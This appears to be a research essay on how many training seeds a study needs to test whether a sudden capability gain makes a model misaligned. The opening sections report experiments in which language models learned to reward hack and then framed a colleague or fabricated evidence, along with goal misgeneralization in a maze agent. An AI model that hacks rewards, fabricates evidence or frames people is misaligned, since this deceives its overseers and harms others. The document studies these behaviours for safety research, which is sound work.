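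Jose and Stastny plotted misalignment at each training step, averaging separately over runs that learned to hack and runs that did not. Misalignment rose as hacking began, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. This is probably the closest existing comparison to seed timing, because it compares runs at the same number of steps. How close it is depends on why some runs never hacked. Jose and Stastny also trained models in a patched environment without the loopholes, and those runs differ from the hackers in their training as well as in what they learned. Runs that had the loopholes but never found them would be better controls, but they might be unusual in other ways, and with four or five runs per condition, there would be few of them.

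Learning to hack doesn't always make a model misaligned. When the prompt described hacking as acceptable during training, the models still learned to hack but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned it. In another condition, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models hacked sooner and ended up more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents also raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, so they can't be treated as changing only when the transition happens.

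Golechha, Black and Bloom ran similar experiments at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Several open models learned to hack reliably, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. Two seeds of one seven-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. For most runs, the researchers picked a checkpoint just after hacking peaked, so they compared runs at a similar time since hacking began but possibly after different amounts of training. They have released checkpoints, which may make it possible to compare some of the runs at equal steps without new training.

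A seed-timing study would also need a repeatable way to date the onset of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the first step at which two smoothed signals both pass their thresholds. The signals are the gap between the flawed reward and an accurate one, and the prevalence of the shortcut among high-scoring answers. The procedure repeats this with 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most common step.

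### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

Reward hacking is an awkward test of Soares's claim because it is both a skill and a kind of misbehaviour. A small agent would make the two easier to separate. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks to move a mouse to some cheese on an 11 × 11 grid, often with the cheese in the top-left corner. The agents learned in sudden stages. At first they moved up or left at random, and by the end they went straight to the cheese. The experiments included 25 seeds, and an automatic rule identified each stage.

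*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same kind of world to study goal misgeneralization. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as competent behaviour towards an unintended goal. If the cheese is nearly always in the corner during training, an agent may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the cheese is somewhere else.

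In Elliott and colleagues' open grid, reaching the corner takes almost no skill, so a seed-timing study would need walls inside the grid. It could go as follows:

1. Train many seeds on random mazes with the same settings and the cheese nearly always in the top-left corner.
2. Save every seed at the same steps.
3. Measure capability as the share of ordinary mazes the agent solves, and date its onset by the first of three consecutive checkpoints above 80%.
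4. Measure alignment by placing the mouse one move from the corner and one move from the cheese. Of the times it moves to either, record how often it picks the corner.

The alignment test doesn't require finding a route, so an agent that can't yet solve mazes can still show a preference. A pilot study would have to find a mix of cheese positions for which the preference for the corner appears partway through training.

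The table gives invented results for two groups of seeds, one with onset at step 6,000 and the other at step 9,000. Each figure is the percentage of choices that favour the corner.

| What drives the preference | Seeds | Step 5,000 | Step 7,500 | Step 10,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transition | Early | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| | Late | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Duration | Early | 65 | 73 | 82 |
| | Late | 65 | 73 | 82 |
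| Run speed | Early | 68 | 77 | 88 |
| | Late | 62 | 68 | 75 |

If the transition matters, each group's preference changes after its own onset, and the late seeds still have no preference at step 7,500. If only the length of training matters, the two groups have the same preference at every step. If run speed drives both the skill and the preference, the early seeds are already ahead at step 5,000, before either onset, and the gap widens with no sudden change at either onset.

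A precursor shared by the skill and the preference is harder to detect, because it would produce results like those in the first two rows. Ruling one out would require a randomized intervention that changes when the skill appears without affecting the precursor. If some seeds prefer the corner well before they can solve mazes, the skill isn't necessary for the preference.

A positive result would show that a jump in skill can change what an agent pursues, at least in a maze. A negative result would be only weak evidence against Soares's claim, which concerns ability broad enough to reshape the world. Soares also expects AI systems to improve on measures of alignment before their abilities become that broad, and concedes that sceptics may therefore remain unconvinced until it is too late.

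### Misalignment that was already there

Soares writes that when capabilities leap forward, a system's alignment properties "are revealed to be shallow", which suggests the weakness was already there. If so, a timing study could find a real jump in misbehaviour at onset even though the agent's goals had not changed.

Suppose a model tries to frame its colleague in 40% of tests both before and after the transition, but its success rate at fabricating convincing evidence rises from 10% to 90%. The observed rate of framing will rise from 4% to 36%. The researcher can measure the model's ability separately, for example by openly asking for a fabricated document in a harmless exercise. Dividing the observed rate of framing by the success rate in that exercise gives 40% both times. This calculation assumes that the model fabricates evidence equally well whether or not anyone asks it to.

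Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned models can have hidden misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning draws on a persona the model already had. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training two models before misalignment appeared, then gave them prompts designed to bring it out. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as its counterpart trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B did about as badly as its fully trained, misaligned version. A researcher should therefore also give such prompts to the control runs that have not yet gone through the transition. If these runs misbehave as much as those that have, the transition has affected how easily the misalignment shows, not whether it exists.

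Scoring can also create a false link between misalignment and capability. Golechha and colleagues had to correct tests that counted gibberish and confusion as misalignment. On such a test, a model will seem to become better aligned just by learning to write clearly. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Under that rule, a model can seem to become less aligned when it starts to write clearly, because more of its answers can count. Reporting alignment and coherence separately at every checkpoint would expose both problems.

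### Similar onsets and noisy answers

Fine-tuning seeds usually start from the same pretrained weights, so their onsets may hardly differ. Both DeepSeek seeds were last safe at step 8, but each run had only about eight checkpoints, so their onsets could still be several steps apart. The starting weights also affect the outcome. Zhang and colleagues could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions afterwards. Onsets may vary more in reinforcement learning, because the model in each run has to find a loophole through its own attempts. Agents trained from scratch, like the mouse, don't have this problem because they don't start from pretrained weights.

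Language models also answer the same question differently each time. Sampling alone gives the invented 8-point difference between runs A and B a standard error of about 6 points with 100 tests per run, or about 1.5 points with 1,600. The mouse is easier to measure here too, because a researcher can calculate the network's probability of each move directly.

More tests don't remove differences between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents across 30 seeds, separates the sources of such variation. If every run faces the same questions, and we leave out how hard each question is for all runs alike, the variance of a group's average score is

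σ²_seed / n_s + σ²_seed×question / (n_s n_q) + σ²_noise / (n_s n_q n_r),

where n_s is the number of seeds, n_q the number of questions and n_r the number of answers to each. The middle term arises because some seeds do worse on particular questions. Collecting more answers reduces only the last term, and adding questions reduces the last two, but only more seeds can reduce the first.

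## How many seeds such a study needs

The number of seeds limits what a timing study can detect, no matter how many tests each model takes. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a statistical test at the 5% level, meaning one that reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The seed counts below use that standard and a two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction.

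### Two groups at one step

Suppose N runs reach the same step and a share p of them have changed. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome between runs in the same group. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of

σ / √(N p(1 − p)).

The difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Writing the true difference as d standard deviations and solving for N gives

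N ≈ 7.85 / (d² p(1 − p)).

In the invented figures for runs A and B, the transition raised the unwanted behaviour by 8 points. If the rates of otherwise similar runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, then d = 1, and a study with half its runs changed needs 32 seeds. If the standard deviation is 16 points, d = 0.5 and the study needs 126. (Having to estimate σ from the same runs adds about two seeds in each case.)

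Measured bias can vary a lot between seeds. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) measured how closely the gender bias of 25 BERT models followed the actual gender balance of 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.15, so even a study with 32 such models could reliably detect a transition's effect on the correlation only if the effect was at least about 0.15.

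With ten seeds split five and five, the difference between the groups has to be about 2 standard deviations to be detectable, which would be 16 points in the first example. For a correlation between two onsets, ten seeds give 80% power only if the true correlation is at least about 0.8. PolyPythias has ten seeds for each model size. Pooling all five sizes, and comparing each run only with others of its own size, would lower the detectable correlation to about 0.4, assuming the relationship is the same at every size.

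Published experiments often fall short of these numbers. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, ten networks trained with an intervention grokked 5,020 steps later on average than ten ordinary ones, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. The one-sided p-value was 0.044, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 65 runs in total, and this experiment had 20.

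In very small studies, the number of runs in each group also limits how low the p-value can go, however large the effect. An exact permutation test relabels the runs as changed or unchanged in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Three changed and three unchanged runs allow 20 labellings. Even if every changed run behaves worse than every unchanged one, the reverse labelling gives an equally large difference, so p cannot go below 2/20 = 0.10. Four changed and four unchanged runs allow 70 labellings and a minimum of 0.029. With ten seeds of which only one has changed, the minimum is again 0.10.

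For pairs of branched runs, the equivalent test recomputes the statistic for every possible combination of signs on the pair differences. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.063, so reaching the 5% level takes at least six pairs (2/64 = 0.031).

### The spread of onsets

Dividing runs into changed and unchanged ignores how long ago each one changed. If the effect keeps growing after onset, a researcher can wait until every run has changed and then regress the outcome at a single step on the onset. The number of seeds needed is

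N ≈ 7.85 σ² / (β² Var τ),

where β is the difference in outcome for each step of difference in onset.

Suppose the behaviour rises by 2 points per thousand steps after onset, σ is 8 points and the mean onset is step 7,500. If the onsets have a CV of 31%, the median in Sahasrabudhe's experiments, their standard deviation is 2,325 steps and the study needs 24 seeds. If the CV is 8%, Kataria's median, the standard deviation is 600 steps and the study needs 349 seeds. For a given mean onset, the number of seeds needed is proportional to 1/CV², so theAI study with the smaller CV needs about 15 times as many.

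The spread in steps matters more than the CV when comparing transitions that happen at different times. The third state change in the smallest PolyPythias models had a CV of only 3%, but it came around step 72,000, so its standard deviation was about 2,200 steps. By the same formula, a study of a transition with that spread would need 26 seeds.

This regression would miss a jump of constant size, because every run has already made the jump by the time the effect is measured. Comparing changed with unchanged runs at the median onset would detect such a jump. For a steadily growing effect, however, that comparison needs about six times as many seeds as the regression, because half the runs show no effect yet and most of the others changed too recently to show a large one.

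The formula also covers the slope test, with β as the gap between two candidate slopes and σ as the scatter of the behaviour's onset around the line. For behaviour P in the earlier table, the slope would be 1 under a fixed lag and 1.25 under differences in run speed. Telling these slopes apart takes 32 seeds if the scatter is half the spread of the transition's onsets, and 126 if it equals that spread.

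Estimating the effect of duration from the same data makes the job harder. Suppose the checkpoints are spread evenly from the start of training to twice the mean onset, m. The training step then has a variance of m²/3, while time since onset has a variance of m²/3 + CV²m². Only the second term varies independently of duration, so fitting both effects multiplies the variance of the estimated slope by

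1 + 1/(3 CV²).

This is about 53 at a CV of 8% and 4.5 at 31%. A sudden jump is easier to separate from duration than a steady rise is. If the onsets follow a bell curve and the researcher fits a separate duration term at every step, the variance of the estimated jump is multiplied by about 0.89/CV, which is about 11 at a CV of 8% and 2.9 at 31%.

### Checkpoints are not extra seeds

Ten PolyPythias runs supply 1,540 checkpoints but only ten onsets. Checkpoints from one run also share its initial weights and its history, so their outcomes tend to be high or low together. Statisticians call this clustering. If any two checkpoints of a run have a correlation of ρ, then averaging m of them is worth

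m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With ρ = 0.9, ten checkpoints are worth 1.10 measurements, and no number of checkpoints can be worth more than 1.11. A researcher who treats ten such checkpoints as independent will report a standard error about three times too small.

One solution is to reduce each run to a single number before comparing runs. When Sellam and colleagues fine-tune the same pretrained model several times, they average the results so that each pretraining seed counts once.

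Clustering makes a good baseline more valuable. At a correlation of 0.9, subtracting the baseline reduces the number of seeds needed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation from 126 to 26.

### Onsets that are imprecise or missing

With checkpoints Δ steps apart, dating each onset to the midpoint adds an error with a standard deviation of Δ/√12, or 289 steps when Δ is 1,000. This error flattens the line in the slope test and in any other regression on onset, shrinking the true slope by a factor of

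Var τ / (Var τ + Δ²/12).

The onsets in Howe's 30 runs had a standard deviation of roughly 450 steps. If Howe had saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, an estimated slope on onset would have shrunk to about 0.7 of its true value, and detecting it would have taken about 40% more seeds. With a checkpoint every 200 steps, the estimated slope is 0.98 of its true value.

A study also needs more seeds if its regression on onset leaves out runs that have not changed when training ends, because this removes the latest onsets, which are among the most informative. Suppose the onsets follow a bell curve. If training stops one standard deviation after the mean onset, 16% of runs have yet to change, and the study needs 1.9 times as many seeds as it would if every run had changed. It needs 5.5 times as many if training stops at the mean, and 15% more if training stops two standard deviations after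 it.

Leaving out runs that have not made the transition can also bias an average. In another experiment in *Spectral Entropy Collapse*, two of 30 networks had not grokked by step 50,000, and the reported average delay of 8,304 steps appears to be based on only the other 28. Including the two as if they had grokked at step 50,000, the earliest they could have, raises the average to about 10,100 steps.

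Survival models use such runs instead of discarding them. Let S(t) be the probability that a run has not changed by step t. A run known to have changed between steps 7,000 and 8,000 contributes the probability S(7,000) − S(8,000) to the fit, and a run still unchanged at the end of training at step T contributes S(T).

Kataria fitted a Weibull model, in which

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k),

to all 356 runs, including the 59 that had not changed. The scale c depends on the training settings. The estimate of k was 1.4, which means that a run's chance of changing in the next step rises slowly the longer it has waited. A Weibull curve with that k has a CV of about 72%, nine times Kataria's median for seeds. The difference probably comes from errors in predicting how the settings affect onset, so a study of seeds needs a curve fitted to repeated runs of one recipe.

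The Weibull model assumes that every run will change eventually. A "cure model", which medical statisticians use because some patients never relapse, also estimates the share of runs that will never change. It works well only if training continues long after the last observed onset. That share is also hard to estimate from a few seeds. Even if all ten seeds in a study change, the share of runs that never change could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

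A survival model can also treat the first appearance of the unwanted behaviour as the event. Each time a run first shows the behaviour, a Cox model compares that run with all the runs that haven't shown it by that step. If the transition makes the behaviour more likely, the run that shows it will more often be one that has already gone through the transition. Each comparison is made at a single training step, so the general effect of training duration cancels. A run that never shows the behaviour stays in the comparisons for as long as it trains. As in the other designs, runs that learn faster overall could still produce a false link between the transition and the behaviour.

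### Seeds, test questions and evaluation noise

A study's result depends on the test questions as well as the seeds. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both:

1. From the seeds in the study, draw the same number at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the test questions in the same way.
3. Recalculate the result from those seeds and questions.
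4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

One test of this resampling method compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. One set of 25 models had 50,000 extra steps of training on text with swapped gender pronouns, while another 25 trained on such text from the start. The average bias correlation was 0.256 in the first set and 0.192 in the second. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005 for this difference, resampling only the 60 occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. The difference looked strong when only the seeds were resampled because that analysis ignored chance variation from the choice of occupations.

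For seed timing, a researcher would resample whole runs, keeping each run's onset and all its checkpoints together. Branches from the same checkpoint would also stay together, like the matched models in the paired version of the Multi-Bootstrap. The method's mathematical guarantee applies to large samples, and the method becomes unreliable with very few seeds. With three seeds, one draw in nine consists of the same seed three times.

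Repeating the evaluation of a saved model shows how much of the spread is measurement noise. The weights don't change, so any difference between repeats comes from the evaluation. With R repeats, the variance between runs' average scores is approximately

σ²_seed + σ²_noise / R.

If that variance is 80 with three repeats and the noise variance is 48, the seed variance is 80 − 48/3 = 64, which is a standard deviation of 8 points. Detecting an 8-point effect would then take 55 seeds with one evaluation per run, 40 with three, and at least 32 however many evaluations each run gets.

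*Memory or a Clock?* reports this calculation for agents that search a small grid for a red ball. It compares an agent with memory and one without, using the same 30 seeds for each and repeating every evaluation three times. Evaluation noise accounted for 25% of the variance between seeds in the gap in final success rate. Detecting a 10-point gap would take 11 paired seeds if each agent were evaluated once per seed, or nine if each were evaluated three times.

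A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task was much less reliable. An agent passed if it scored above a threshold twice in a row. Noise accounted for 76% of the variance in this verdict, and repeating the evaluations changed it for eight of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point gap in the share of agents that learned the task would take 93 seeds, or 46 with three repeats.

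That warning applies to timing studies because researchers usually date onsets with a similar rule. A lucky score near the threshold can move the recorded onset by one or more checkpoints. Averaging several evaluations before applying the threshold reduces the problem without more training.

### What a small pilot can show

These formulas require values for σ and the spread of onsets, but a pilot study of three to five seeds estimates both poorly. The number of seeds required is proportional to σ², so a 10% error in σ changes it by about 20%. The table shows how many seeds the main study might need when the pilot's σ suggests 32. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, assuming normally distributed outcomes.

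| Seeds in the pilot | Seeds the main study might need |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9 to 1,260 |
| 5 | 11 to 264 |
| 10 | 15 to 107 |
| 30 | 20 to 58 |

A five-seed pilot can therefore show that a study is hopeless or easy, but not whether it needs 30 seeds or 100. Overestimating the spread of onsets is more dangerous than underestimating it, because an overestimate makes the study seem to need fewer seeds than it does.

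The gaps in the three-seed pilot for *Memory or a Clock?* ranged from 17 to 42 points. The average gap in the 30-seed study was 25 points, with a 95% interval of 21 to 30.

Pilot runs can count towards the main study if the researcher uses only their onsets to choose the number of seeds. Checking the unwanted behaviour and adding seeds until the result becomes significant would produce false positives more than 5% of the time.

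### Getting more from each seed

Saving more checkpoints near the expected onset is usually the improvement that takes the fewest resources. The 165 checkpoints that Sellam and colleagues released take up about 68 gigabytes, or 0.4 gigabytes each. Checkpoints that can restart training are larger because they include the optimizer's state. Saving more often dates each onset more accurately but doesn't move the onsets further apart, so it helps most when the gap between checkpoints is larger than the true spread of onsets.

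Choosing the right step for the comparison reduces the number of seeds needed without adding any work. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 32 seeds at the median onset, when half the runs have changed, compared with 88 when only one in ten has. The researcher should choose the step from the onsets alone, before looking at the behaviour. At the median, however, both groups are still close to the transition. With a mean onset of 7,500 steps and a CV of 8%, the changed runs are on average only about 480 steps past onset, and the controls are about 480 steps short of it. Slow effects will barely have begun, and many controls may already have a precursor.

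Using a training recipe in which the timing of the transition varies more between seeds can reduce the number of seeds needed much further, but it makes the training less realistic. The image networks that Hu and colleagues made less stable are an example.

Partial reinitialization, the method Zhao and colleagues used on Qwen, lets researchers study a realistic model without repeating its pretraining. However, it shows how a model relearns a skill, which may differ from how the model first learned it. A timing study would also first have to measure how widely the onsets vary across seeds.

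### What the seeds cost

Hundreds of seeds are practical for small models. The networks in *Spectral Entropy Collapse* took about 5.3 minutes each on one graphics processor, so 349 would take about 31 hours. The 60 runs in the 30-seed grid study took about six and a half hours on a laptop, including the repeated evaluations. Each addition model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments took at most six hours on an Nvidia A100 data-centre processor, so all 200 seeds at one model size would take at most 1,200 hours.

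Language-model pretraining costs much more. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, estimated that training 25 seeds of their suite would cost about $10 million, which they called "ruinously expensive". If that figure covers all eight model sizes, it comes to just under $3 per A100-hour. Van der Wal and colleagues later trained models only up to 410 million weights because they lacked compute, choosing more seeds and checkpoints over larger models.

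Prices and processors have changed since 2023, so processor hours are a better guide than that total. The table uses the hours that Biderman and colleagues report for one run of each model. The last column is for a study of a transition around step 7,500 that stops every run at step 15,000 but keeps the learning-rate schedule of the full 143,000 steps.

| Weights | One full run, A100-hours | 32 full runs | 32 runs to step 15,000 |
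|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 510 | 16,300 | 1,700 |
| 410 million | 2,540 | 81,300 | 8,500 |
| 1 billion | 4,830 | 155,000 | 16,200 |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | 2.3 million | 243,000 |

At an illustrative price of $2 per hour, 32 shortened runs of the 410-million-weight model would cost about $17,000, and 32 full runs of the largest model would cost about $4.6 million. Stopping runs early makes studies of early transitions much cheaper, but those studies can't measure effects that take most of training to appear.

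### Seed counts by design

The table gives the approximate number of seeds needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The regressions assume a mean onset of step 7,500 and a standard deviation of 8 points between runs. The counts don't allow for differences in run speed or for a shared precursor, either of which can bias the estimate no matter how many seeds are used.

| Design | Effect to detect | Seeds |
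|---|---|---|
| Two groups, half changed | 2 standard deviations | 10 |
| Two groups, half changed | 1 standard deviation | 32 |
| Two groups, half changed | 0.5 standard deviations | 126 |
| Two groups, half changed, minus a baseline with a correlation of 0.9 | 0.5 standard deviations | 26 |
| Two groups, one in ten changed | 1 standard deviation | 88 |
| Correlation between two onsets | 0.8 | 10 |
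| Correlation between two onsets | 0.5 | 29 |
| Slope test, scatter half the spread of onsets | A slope of 1 rather than 1.25 | 32 |
| Regression on onset, CV of 31% | 2 points per thousand steps | 24 |
| Regression on onset, CV of 8% | 2 points per thousand steps | 349 |
| Pairs of branches, one of each pair nudged at random | Half the standard deviation of the pairs' differences | 32, with two branches each |
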